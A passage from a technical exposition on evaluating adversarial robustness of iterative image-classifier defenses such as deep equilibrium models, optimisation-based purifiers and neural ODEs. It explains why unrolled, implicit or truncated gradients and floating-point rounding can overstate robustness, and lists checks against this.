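The simplest case is $z_k = 0.8z_{k-1} + 0.2x$, starting from zero. After $K$ passes, the derivative of $z_K$ with respect to $x$ is $1 - 0.8^K$, of which pass $t$ contributes $0.2 \times 0.8^{K-t}$. The derivative is 0.2 after one pass, about 0.89 after 10 and about 0.99999 after 50. In the 50-pass loop, the first pass contributes about 0.0000036 and the last contributes 0.2. If the loop starts from the image instead, so that $z_0 = x$, the starting state adds $0.8^K$ and the derivative is 1 for every $K$.

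This loop is gradient descent on $\tfrac12(z-x)^2$ with a step size of 0.2, and it works like a simplified Defense-GAN. Suppose Defense-GAN's generator were linear, $G(z) = Wz$, and the search minimised $\tfrac12\|Wz - x\|^2$ with a small step size $\alpha$. The derivative of the reconstruction $Wz_K$ would have a singular value of $1 - (1-\alpha s^2)^K$ for each non-zero singular value $s$ of $W$, and zeros elsewhere. More steps bring the non-zero values closer to 1, and the reconstruction approaches the nearest-point projection, which keeps the tangent part of the gradient. Real generators are nonlinear, so this describes them at best near a solution.

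### The gradient at the fixed point

If $f$ contracts in $z$ with factor $c$, the states approach a fixed point $z^* = f(z^*, x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives $D = BD + C$, with both Jacobians taken at $z^*$, and so

$$D = (I - B)^{-1} C .$$

The inverse exists because $B$ shortens every vector to at most $c$ times its length, so $I - B$ keeps at least a fraction $1-c$ of it. The largest singular value of $D$ is therefore at most $\|C\|/(1-c)$. It also has a floor. Since $C = (I-B)D$, and $I-B$ lengthens a vector by at most $1+c$, we have

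$$\frac{\|C\|}{1+c} \;\le\; \|D\| \;\le\; \frac{\|C\|}{1-c} .$$

The limits do not depend on the number of passes. With $c = 0.8$ and $\|C\| = 0.2$ they are 0.11 and 1, and the scalar loop is at the upper limit. The input gradient can still be small if the classifier's loss is flat, or if the loss gradient lies in directions that $D$ suppresses, but adding passes will not make it smaller in the long run.

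If $c$ and the bound on $\|C\|$ hold everywhere, the upper limit also restricts the attacker, because a perturbation $\delta$ moves the fixed point by at most $\|C\|\|\delta\|/(1-c)$. This protection weakens quickly as $c$ approaches 1. At $c = 0.99$, the fixed point may move by up to $100\|C\|\|\delta\|$.

Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, trained an equilibrium model on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and found that 10 steps of PGD cut its accuracy from 92.53% to zero. Researchers had hoped these models would resist small perturbations because their fixed point is a local attractor. But the attractor pulls a perturbed state back only while the input $x$ stays fixed. The attacker changes $x$, which moves the attractor itself. In the scalar loop, the attractor moves by the same amount as the input. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial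 Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) similarly argues that many iterative optimisation algorithms are differentiable in their input and that small input changes can notably alter their output.

### Unrolled, implicit and last-step gradients

*One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter, 2023) compares three of the ways to compute the derivative of such a loop.

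The unrolled gradient applies the recursion for $D_k$ through every pass. Backpropagation does this but has to store all the intermediate states, so memory grows with $K$. The implicit gradient evaluates $(I-B)^{-1}C$ at the final state as though that state were the fixed point. In practice, software solves $u = B^\top u + \nabla\ell(z)$ for $u$ and returns $C^\top u$, which requires only the final state. The last-step gradient backpropagates through only the final pass and treats the state entering it as a constant, which amounts to replacing $(I-B)^{-1}$ with $I$.

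In the scalar loop at $K = 10$, these give 0.89, 1 and 0.2. Bolte and colleagues bound the last-step error by $c/(1-c)$ times the size of the input Jacobian, plus a term that disappears as the state converges. At $c = 0.8$ the first term is $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$, which equals the error here, and more passes do not reduce it. The last-step gradient is accurate when the state Jacobian is close to zero, as it is for Newton's method near a solution. For slower loops like this one, backpropagating through more passes helps, and using the last ten instead of one reduces the error to $0.8^{10}$, about 0.11.

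A constant factor of five does not affect PGD, but the last-step gradient can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the state has two numbers, $a = x$ and $b = 0.8b + x$, and the margin is $a - 0.5b$. At the fixed point $b = 5x$, so the margin is $-1.5x$ and falls as $x$ rises. The last-step derivative is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so PGD would push $x$ the wrong way at every step. Backpropagating through two passes gives 0.1, which still has the wrong sign, and backpropagating through three gives −0.22, which has the right sign. Looped networks are also commonly trained with the last-step gradient. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds that the fixed-point assumption behind this approximation does not hold trivially in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network that repeatedly updates a hidden state.

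### Why the derivative can get worse before it gets better

The implicit and unrolled gradients both become exact as the state converges, but the unrolled one may first move away from its limit. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for gradient descent on quadratic problems. The error in the Jacobian can rise during a burn-in phase while the state steadily improves. With the step size that gives the fastest eventual convergence, the burn-in can last about as many steps as the problem's condition number (the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest), and the paper's bound on the error can grow by a similar factor. A smaller step size avoids the rise if the slope at the starting point does not depend on the parameter, but the loop then converges more slowly.

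Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extended the analysis to general smooth contractions. In the notation used here, their bound is

$$\|D_k - D\| \;\le\; c^k \|D_0 - D\| + k\,c^{k-1}\,\Gamma\,\|z_0 - z^*\| ,$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how quickly the two Jacobians change as the state moves. The factor $k$ has a simple origin. Each pass computes its Jacobians at a state that is still some way from the fixed point, which introduces an error proportional to $c^i$ at pass $i$, and the remaining passes shrink that error by $c^{k-i-1}$. Every pass therefore leaves the same amount, $c^{k-1}$, and there are $k$ of them. At $c = 0.8$ the product $kc^{k-1}$ peaks at about 2 after four or five passes and is below 0.001 after 50. At $c = 0.99$ it peaks at about 37, near pass 100. Because this is only an upper bound, the rise need not happen. It cannot happen in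 the scalar loop, where both Jacobians are constant and $\Gamma = 0$.

Both papers measure error against the derivative of the fixed point, which is what matters when tuning a parameter of an optimisation problem. An attacker instead needs the derivative of the computation the defense actually runs. If the defense runs $K$ plain passes, that derivative is the unrolled gradient, including the burn-in.

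A loop whose input sets the strength of the contraction shows how far apart the two can be. The example is $z_k = (1 - 0.2x)z_{k-1} + 0.2$, starting at $z_0 = -9$, with derivatives taken at $x = 1$. The fixed point is $1/x$, so its derivative there is −1. The relative residual in the table, $\|f(z,x) - z\| / \|f(z,x)\|$, is the size of the change one more pass would make, relative to the updated state.

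| Passes | Relative residual | Unrolled | Implicit | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | 3.51 | 3.10 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.31 | 1.13 | −0.31 | −0.03 |
| 20 | 0.025 | −0.41 | −0.88 | −0.17 |
| 30 | 0.0025 | −0.91 | −0.99 | −0.20 |
| 50 | 0.00003 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 |

The unrolled column gives the exact gradient for a defense that stops at that pass. At 12 passes both alternatives have the wrong sign, so an attacker who followed either one would move the input in the direction that helps the defense. At four passes the signs happen to agree, although the residual is larger. A large residual therefore means that the implicit formula is no longer justified, but it doesn't indicate the direction of the error.

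Mehmood and colleagues recommend leaving the early passes out of the derivative. Skipping the first $T$ passes multiplies the troublesome term by a further $c^T$ and saves memory. An attacker loses almost nothing by doing this if the loop has converged, but if the loop stops early, the result estimates the derivative of a fixed point the defense never reaches instead of the derivative of the deployed defense.

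### An equilibrium model that had not reached equilibrium

Yang and colleagues used only unaltered images to train the model whose accuracy PGD reduced to zero. They also trained equilibrium models on adversarial examples generated with 10 steps of PGD at 8/255. The smaller design, DEQ-Large, has about 10 million parameters. It finds its fixed point with Broyden's method, which starts from a state of zero and uses successive residuals to estimate how far to move. A second, independent solver solves the backward equation for $u$.

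With 8 forward and 7 backward steps and the implicit gradient in training, the model classified 78.24% of unaltered images correctly. Under PGD with the implicit gradient, accuracy rose to 79.97% after 10 steps and 80.10% after 1,000, so the perturbations on balance helped the classifier. PGD with an unrolled gradient reduced accuracy to 37.07% after 10 steps and 36.39% after 1,000. The Square attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradient, reduced it to 5.95%.

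The relative residual explains the failure. It was above 0.75 at every step of the solver, so another pass would have changed the state by more than three quarters of its length. The implicit formula comes from differentiating $z^* = f(z^*, x)$, which this model's final state did not satisfy even approximately.

Training had probably also destroyed the contraction. In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues made the usual penalty on the state Jacobian eight times stronger and kept the same solver settings. The Jacobian's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, still rose far above 1 late in training, while accuracy under the implicit-gradient attack exceeded 60%. The scalar loop shows how this can affect a gradient. If 1.5 replaces 0.8, so that $z_k = 1.5z_{k-1} + 0.2x$, the formula gives $0.2/(1-1.5) = -0.4$, while the derivative of the actual passes grows from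 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.95 and keeps growing. The formula gives the derivative of the fixed point, $-0.4x$, but the passes move away from that point. Broyden's method can in principle reach such a point, and the formula would then be correct, but this solver was far from one.

The unrolled gradient in these experiments was itself an approximation, obtained by running a few more damped passes from the solver's final state and backpropagating through those instead of through Broyden's steps. The training setup used five passes, each moving the state halfway to $f(z, x)$. This approximation was enough to expose the failure, but the Square attack lowered accuracy by a further 31 percentage points, so 37.07% was also a large overestimate of the model's robust accuracy.

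*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) points out that earlier robustness tests of equilibrium models also relied on approximate gradients, which raises the same concern about masking.

### Printing the residual

The check takes one extra evaluation of $f$ per image. An evaluator should report the relative residual for both clean and attacked images, at the solver settings that the defense uses in deployment, because a general equilibrium model isn't guaranteed to converge on either. Monotone equilibrium models restrict the layers they can use to guarantee that a fixed point exists and that the solver finds it.

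Yang and colleagues then trained models with more solver steps. Each row below is a separately trained model, listed with its forward and backward step counts.

| Gradient in training | Solver steps | Clean accuracy | PGD, implicit | PGD, unrolled | Training speed (images per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 8 / 7 | 78.24% | 79.97% | 37.07% | 28.3 |
| Implicit | 18 / 20 | 73.16% | 39.92% | 40.00% | 22.3 |
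| Implicit | 30 / 30 | 81.17% | 41.51% | 37.12% | 7.6 |
| Implicit | 50 / 50 | 73.51% | 37.29% | 36.70% | 5.3 |
| Unrolled | 8 / 7 | 78.03% | 48.03% | 42.67% | 35.4 |

The solver converged at 18 and 20 steps, where the implicit and unrolled gradients produced almost identical attacks. Training with the unrolled gradient also preserved the fixed point, used only 8 forward steps and ran faster. The final relative residual was 0.04, but accuracy measured with the implicit attack was still more than 5 points too high.

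A small residual can leave a large error in the implicit gradient because the formula amplifies it. For a contraction with factor $c$, the distance from the current state to the fixed point is at most the residual $\|f(z,x)-z\|$ divided by $1-c$. Bolte and colleagues bound the error of the implicit gradient, with a leading term of that distance times a constant over $(1-c)^2$. Apart from the constant, the two bounds together multiply the residual by up to $1/(1-c)^3$, which is 125 at $c = 0.8$ and 8,000 at $c = 0.95$, so no single residual threshold suits every model. It is safer to tighten the solver until both the residual and the attack's success stop changing, then test the resulting adversarial images on the defense at its original settings.

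### The comparison after repair

For their final comparison, Yang and colleagues used the models trained with the unrolled gradient. They changed the defense to classify the average of all the solver's states instead of the last one, and they added attacks on the loop's intermediate states. AutoAttack in the table is a standard set of four attacks that includes two variants of PGD with adaptive step sizes and the Square attack.

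| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| DEQ-Large | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| DEQ-XL | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Under AutoAttack, DEQ-Large is level with an ordinary network of its size and DEQ-XL is about two points ahead. But 10 steps of PGD lowered the accuracy of both equilibrium models more than AutoAttack did, while AutoAttack was the stronger attack on the ordinary networks. Yang and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack overfits to the particular gradient it receives, and that the gradients at intermediate states are only approximate. A model's robust accuracy is at most its accuracy under the strongest attack, so it is fairer to compare the lower figure for each model. DEQ-Large then has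 47.12% against 48.51% for the ordinary network, and DEQ-XL has 51.70% against 52.19%. By this measure the equilibrium models are slightly behind, and they also have lower clean accuracy.

The result depends heavily on the averaging. Without it, the strongest version of AutoAttack cut DEQ-Large's accuracy to 37.27%. The figures for the ordinary networks come from an earlier publication, and Yang and colleagues did not report the variation between training runs, so gaps of about a point mean little. The experiments support the conclusion that adversarial training makes an equilibrium model roughly as robust as it makes an ordinary network, with no apparent gain from the attractor.

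### Later evaluations

The same mismatch appears in a newer kind of loop, which Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) studied in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*. A small network first learns to output the image's pixel value at each position, and the classifier then takes part of that network's fitted parameters as input instead of the image. The fitting uses gradient descent on the reconstruction error, so the image enters at every step, as in Defense-GAN. The study used no adversarial training.

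On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the classifier's clean accuracy was 89.1%. At a limit of 8/256, two attacks that backpropagated through only part of the fitting process reduced accuracy to about 64% to 66%, and AutoAttack did no better. At 16/256, accuracy was 74.5% under PGD with the implicit gradient, 54% under PGD with the gradient unrolled through the whole fitting process, about 44% under the two attacks that used part of it, and 35.1% under AutoAttack. At 32/256, accuracy was 34.1% under the best of the gradient attacks that Shor and colleagues designed for these classifiers, but only 5% under AutoAttack. The apparent robustness at the larger limits was therefore mostly due to the weakness of the gradient attacks.

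Shor and colleagues attribute the weakness of the implicit attack to fitting that stops before it reaches a minimum, which is another form of the residual problem. They attribute the weakness of full unrolling to vanishing gradients. That explanation seems incomplete, because vanishing gradients remove the contributions of early steps, and an attack that unrolls only the late steps discards those contributions too. One of the two shorter attacks also starts each fit from parameters already fitted to the clean image. Mehmood and colleagues show that starting close to the solution reduces the burn-in error, which may account for part of this attack's advantage. Shor and colleagues did not attempt full unrolling on three-dimensional shapes, where the fitting took 500 steps, because of the memory and time required.

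Equilibrium models themselves seem to have had less scrutiny recently. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, trained them with losses computed at random intermediate states and reported results above those of strong ordinary networks. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) reviews the robustness studies in this area, and the latest it lists are from 2024. McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, built equilibrium models that allow exact gradient calculation with far fewer evaluations of the layer than usual, so an attacker would not have to rely on the solver having converged.

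## Checking that the computed gradient is correct

A tiny input gradient can be correct, and a gradient of ordinary size can point in the wrong direction, for example if an equilibrium model's solver has not converged. PGD with a per-pixel limit uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless rounding flips a sign or sets an entry to zero.

Attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation are slightly more exposed to shrinking gradients. They divide the gradient by its length, which should also remove the scale, but attack code usually adds a constant such as $10^{-12}$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradient is shorter than that constant, the steps shrink too. If each pass multiplies the gradient's length by 0.8 and the classifier's own gradient has length 1, this happens after about 124 passes.

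### Precision limits at 0.8 per pass

Computers store a real number as a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The exponent's range limits how small a number can be, and the number of digits limits how close together two numbers can be. Half precision uses 16 bits, single precision 32 and double precision 64. A second 16-bit format, bfloat16, has nearly the same range as single precision but far fewer digits.

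Backpropagation through the uniform map $g(x) = a + 0.8(x-a)$ multiplies the gradient by 0.8 at every pass. The gradient keeps its full floating-point precision until it falls below the format's normal range. In half precision, the smallest normal number is $2^{-14}$, about 0.00006, and a gradient that starts at 1 falls below it after 44 passes. In single precision, this takes 392 passes. Below the normal range, hardware either keeps fewer and fewer digits or replaces the number with zero.

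Underflow is easy to avoid. The attacker can multiply the gradient by 1.25 after each backward pass, or multiply the loss by a large constant at the start, as half-precision training software commonly does. A constant of 65,536 delays underflow by about 50 passes.

The forward computation fails much sooner. With $a = 0.5$, an input that starts at 1 deviates from $a$ by $0.5 \times 0.8^K$ after $K$ passes. Single-precision numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, and by pass 75 the deviation is less than half that gap. The table gives both limits for each format.

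| Format | Passes until rounding hides the input in the final state | Passes until the gradient leaves the normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 35 | 44 |
| bfloat16 | 25 | 392 |
| Single | 75 | 392 |
| Double | 165 | 3,175 |

In an actual single-precision run, the state gets stuck a little earlier, two floating-point spacings above 0.5, because 0.8 times two spacings rounds back to two. From then on, every input above 0.5 produces exactly the same final state. A finite difference, which compares the outputs at two nearby inputs, is therefore zero between 0.52 and 0.53. Automatic differentiation, the method behind backpropagation, multiplies the derivatives of each pass and returns $0.8^{75}$, about 0.00000005.

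Neither the automatic derivative nor the zero finite difference comes from a software bug. Automatic differentiation gives the slope of the mathematical function, while the finite difference is zero because the computed function is flat except for a jump at 0.5. Inputs below 0.5 get stuck just below it, so a classifier with its boundary at 0.5 still labels each input by the side it started on. The sign of the automatic derivative still leads PGD from 0.52 to that boundary, so the finite difference is the misleading result here.

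### Cancellation in the cross-entropy loss

Rounding can also spoil the gradient in the classifier's loss, before backpropagation reaches the loop. The classifier's raw scores $z_i$ are its logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss, the usual target of PGD, is $-\log p_y$ for the true class $y$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i .$$

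When the classifier is confident, $p_y$ is close to 1, and the subtraction $p_y - 1$ cancels almost all the digits. In single precision, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 when the other probabilities add up to less than about 0.00000003. With two classes, this happens at a margin of about 17.3.

Suppose the true class has logit $20 + 3x$ and the other class has logit $x$. The margin is $20 + 2x$, so an attacker should lower $x$. At $x = 0$ the wrong class has probability $p_2 = 2.1 \times 10^{-9}$, and the correct gradient is $-3p_2 + p_2 = -2p_2$. In single precision the first term becomes zero and only $+p_2$ remains. The gradient has the wrong sign, so PGD raises $x$ at every step. The gradient starts to become zero only at margins above about 87, where $p_2$ falls below the normal range.

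Looping defenses are likely to have this problem. A loop that settles near an attractor gives the classifier almost the same state for every image in that attractor's basin, so training can make the margins very large.

Croce and Hein (2020) made the problem widely known with a measurement in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. They divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defense by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on each version with a perturbation limit of 0.031. Dividing by a positive constant changes no predicted label, so the true robust accuracy stays the same. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was exactly zero on correctly classified images, and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the attack far more effective.

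*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021) repeated the measurement on all images and found that the share of zero gradient entries levelled off at the model's clean accuracy. The zeros appear only on images the model classifies correctly, because the loss is large on the others. PGD was strongest near the natural scale of the logits and weaker at smaller and larger scales.

Very small logits cause a different failure. They are all nearly equal, so softmax gives every wrong class almost the same probability, and the gradient points toward the average of the wrong classes instead of the one closest to overtaking the true class. The attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplies the logits by 10, which probably works by restoring a useful gradient. The paper attributes the gain to fewer zero entries in the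 gradient, but Croce and Hein removed zeros by doing the opposite, dividing the logits.

Published models sometimes have logits of unusual scale. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined the logits of 19 published models and singled out four, including one with very large logits and one with logits close to zero. On those four, standard PGD overestimated robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points compared with stronger attacks.

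### Rescaling the loss

The simplest fix is to divide the logits by a constant before computing the loss, as *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) does for images on which the first attack failed. The C&W attack's loss avoids the exponential because it is the negative of the margin, and its gradient in the example above is −2. An extreme scale can still push it out of range, so Croce and Hein divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which keeps their loss the same when all the logits grow by the same factor.

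Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, asked how much to rescale. Sort the logits so that $z_1$ is the highest and multiply them all by $c$. While the model is still correct, the gradient contains the term

$$c\,(1-p_1)\,\nabla_x (z_2 - z_1),$$

where $p_1$ is the top probability after rescaling. This term moves the input toward a change of label. Yu and colleagues bound its relative error by a fixed rounding error ($2^{-23}$ in single precision) divided by the size of the term, and therefore choose $c$ to make $c(1-p_1)$ as large as possible. They write $c = t/\Delta$, where $\Delta = z_1 - z_2$ is a constant for the purpose of differentiation. The best value is

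$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\, B(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_1)}, \qquad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_1)\,e^{c(z_j-z_1)} .$$

Both sums depend on $t^*$ through $c$, so software must solve the equation numerically, and the attack repeats this at every step because the logits change. With two classes the equation reduces to $t = 1 + e^{-t}$, which gives $t \approx 1.28$, so the margin in the loss is always 1.28, whatever the original was. For the margin of 20 above, this means dividing the logits by about 16, which raises $1-p_1$ from two billionths to 0.22 and restores the correct sign.

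Yu and colleagues compared the losses in 100-step PGD attacks. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 for four of their CIFAR-10 defenses, using their names. All four are training methods for ordinary networks, not looping defenses. The AutoAttack column comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

| Defense | Cross-entropy | C&W loss | Rescaled, $t = 1$ | Rescaled, $t = t^*$ | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
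| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Uncovering limits | 67.96% | 66.70% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

Croce and Hein rescaled the logits of the neural level sets model, and half of its apparent robustness came from the attack's loss. The rescaled loss lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 4 points on most of the other CIFAR models. Rounding to zero probably explains little of those drops, since adversarially trained networks seldom have margins near 17.

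The optimal $t$ was barely better than the earlier choice of $t = 1$, and it was slightly worse on the two ImageNet models. This is unsurprising because $1-p_1$ is millions of times larger than the rounding error at either value. Rescaling at all matters much more than finding the exact optimum. The method still misses some adversarial examples, since AutoAttack found them on a further 7% of images in the MMA row.

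### Second derivatives that software drops

Some purifiers clean an image by running an optimisation on it. They start from the submitted image, $z_0 = x$, and step downhill on a guidance loss $G$ that is low for natural-looking images:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\,\nabla G(z_k), \qquad \frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k} = I - \eta H_k .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $H_k$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $G$ at $z_k$. All of the contraction comes from the Hessian. With two pixels, $G = \tfrac12 z_2^2$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the formula gives the earlier map, which leaves the first pixel unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.8.

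Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, describe how attack code loses the $-\eta H_k$ term. By default, the function that computes $\nabla G$ in the machine-learning library PyTorch returns values without a record of how they depend on $z_k$. The purified image is still correct and no error appears, but backpropagation treats the correction as a constant and uses $I$ instead of $I - \eta H_k$. Setting `create_graph=True` keeps the record. Averaging the gradient over many random draws, the usual treatment for a randomised defense, does not restore the missing term.

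In the two-pixel example, the classifier's margin was $0.1z_1 + z_2$. After 50 passes the correct gradient is $(0.1, 0.00001)$, but the software returns $(0.1, 1)$. A perturbation of length 1 along the first pixel is enough to change the label of the input $(1, 0)$. An attack that follows the returned gradient needs a perturbation of length 10, because it puts almost all of each step into the second pixel, where the loop undoes it. PGD with a per-pixel limit would avoid this problem here because both signs in the returned gradient are right, but with thousands of pixels the signs are not guaranteed to be right.

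If the loop does not start from the image, omitting the record removes the entire gradient. The earlier scalar loop $z_k = 0.8z_{k-1} + 0.2x$ starts from zero, so the image enters only through the inner gradient. Without the record, no path connects the image to the output, and the software returns zero or stops with an error, even though the true derivative is close to 1.

Wesego and Rooshenas re-evaluated CLIPure, which purifies images by optimising them with CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared space. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions were 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Both fell to 0.0% when the record of the computation was kept. Wesego and Rooshenas propose a competing purifier and do not state how many images they used. Still, an image that fools the defense counts however the attacker found it, so the result is hard to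 dismiss unless they ran a different version of the defense.

Wesego and Rooshenas's own purifier, TARO, repeatedly moves the image toward a target that a diffusion model computes from the current image, and it treats the target as constant during each update. The squared distance to a constant target has the Hessian $2I$. If the attack code also treats the target as constant, then every pass that takes a plain gradient step of size $\eta$ has the Jacobian $(1-2\eta)I$, which shrinks the gradient uniformly and ignores how the target changes with the image. Wesego and Rooshenas tested a version that differentiates through the target, and robust accuracy for one variant fell only from 88.57% to 87.13%. That version also changes the defense, so the test does not show how robust the original is to an attack that uses the complete gradient.

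Their main attack also uses a one-step approximation of the gradient. When they ran AutoAttack on 128 images with gradients computed through the whole optimisation, the basic two-scale purifier's accuracy was 71.09%, compared with 88.27% under the main attack. A variant with an additional learned model of adversarial perturbations showed no such drop, with 87.50% under AutoAttack and 86.91% under the main attack. Part of the basic version's drop may come from the change of attack and the small sample. Recomputing the states during the backward pass saves memory and still gives the exact gradient.

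### The stabilised neural ODE

The clearest case of a false result without contraction comes from Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*. They designed a block for a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE) in which two hidden states drive each other:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^\top z - \gamma x), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z).$$

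$W$ holds the trained weights, $\sigma$ is an increasing function, and $\gamma$ is a damping factor, which is zero in the experiments. The block's output is $z$ at time 1.

Without $\sigma$ and damping, the flow rotates the combined state $(x, z)$ and preserves its length. If $x$ and $z$ are single numbers that both start at $s$, and $W = 1$, the output is $s(\cos 1 + \sin 1) \approx 1.38s$, so the output changes 1.38 times as much as the input. Adding $\sigma$ means the flow no longer preserves length, but it still preserves volume, because no state's rate of change depends on that state itself. It therefore cannot shrink every direction, so contraction is a poor explanation for a failed attack.

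The first results looked excellent. Huang and colleagues replaced the first layer of a 10-layer network with the block and trained it only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 91.57% on clean images and 62.35% under 20 steps of PGD (PGD-20) with a perturbation limit of 0.031. The same network without the block, trained with the adversarial training method TRADES, scored 76.29% on clean images and 45.24% under PGD-20. The accuracy of a network built entirely from such blocks fell from 61.62% under PGD-20 to 24.25% under 1,000 steps, an early sign that 20 steps were too few.

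They then varied the numerical solver in a larger network. Each row of the table is a separate network, trained with the solver named in that row.

| Solver | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed step | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| RK4, fixed step | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
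| Bosh3, tolerance 0.1 | 92.85% | 66.00% | 52.84% |
| Bosh3, tolerance 0.001 | 92.38% | 65.03% | 55.31% |

Dopri5 and Bosh3 are adaptive solvers. At each step, Dopri5 computes two estimates of different accuracy, uses their difference to estimate the error, and adjusts the step size to keep that error within the tolerance. A neural ODE without the stable design showed the same pattern, with 0% accuracy under both fixed-step solvers and 42.69% under PGD-20 with Dopri5 at tolerance 0.1.

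The step sizes depend on the image, so they change during an attack. In the ordinary neural ODE at tolerance 0.1, the solver's one intermediate time point shifted from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 PGD steps. At tolerance 0.001, the solver had added a step by the end of the attack. Huang and colleagues conclude that these shifts disturb the gradient and mask it from PGD.

They supported this with attacks on the smaller networks. The C&W attack follows the gradient of the margin. SPSA estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs, without backpropagation.

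| Network | PGD-20 | C&W | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable blocks throughout | 61.62% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| Stable block in the first layer | 62.35% | 0% | 11.68% |
| No stable block, TRADES training | 45.24% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

SPSA was much weaker than PGD on the TRADES network, as expected of an attack that has to estimate its gradient, but far stronger than PGD on the networks with stable blocks. The outputs of those networks therefore responded to small changes in the image in a way that an attacker could use, but the computed cross-entropy gradient did not reflect this.

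The experiments suggest that the solver, not contraction, defeated PGD, but they do not show how. C&W also backpropagated through the adaptive solver and reduced accuracy to 0%, so the gradient through the solver was still usable when the attack used a margin loss. The cross-entropy loss may therefore also be responsible. Training with an adaptive solver may have produced larger logits, and the table of solvers cannot rule this out because each row has different weights. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 7 points for Dopri5 and by 1 for Bosh3, which is a small effect if disturbed step sizes were the cause. Testing one set of weights with several solvers, and running PGD with both losses, would separate the two explanations.

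### The checks, in order

About a hundred correctly classified images are enough for these checks, and they should come before any large attack.

The first check is to compute the input gradient in both the defense's own precision and double precision, and count the entries whose signs differ. For a loop with a factor of 0.8, double precision keeps a trace of the input for 165 passes, compared with 75 in single precision, and the cross-entropy gradient stays nonzero for logit margins up to about 37 instead of 17. If many signs differ, an evaluator can run the attack in double precision and then test the images it finds on the defense as deployed. Matching signs do not rule out missing terms, since both computations would omit them.

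Next, compare the gradient with finite differences along random directions. For a margin $M$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the two sides of

$$\frac{M(x + hv) - M(x - hv)}{2h} \approx \nabla M(x) \cdot v$$

should agree. Rounding error grows as $h$ shrinks, and curvature error grows as $h$ increases. For a margin of about 1 with ordinary curvature, the best $h$ is about 0.006 in single precision, with an error of roughly 0.00002. That is more than the whole slope of 0.000014 after 50 passes at 0.8, so single precision cannot test this gradient. In double precision the best $h$ is about 0.000007 and the error is around $2 \times 10^{-11}$. Several values of $h$ should give the same answer. If the defense is random, both evaluations need the same random draws.

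This test catches the dropped Hessian. In the two-pixel example, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the slope is 0.86 according to the software's gradient and 0.06 by finite difference. Random directions are necessary because a test along the computed gradient alone can miss an error. If the true gradient is $(0.1, 1)$ and the software returns $(0.1, 0)$, the computed gradient points along the first pixel, where the slope is 0.1 either way. But the slope along a random direction in a CIFAR-10 image is typically only about 1/55 of the gradient's length, so it is worth testing both random directions and the direction of the computed gradient.

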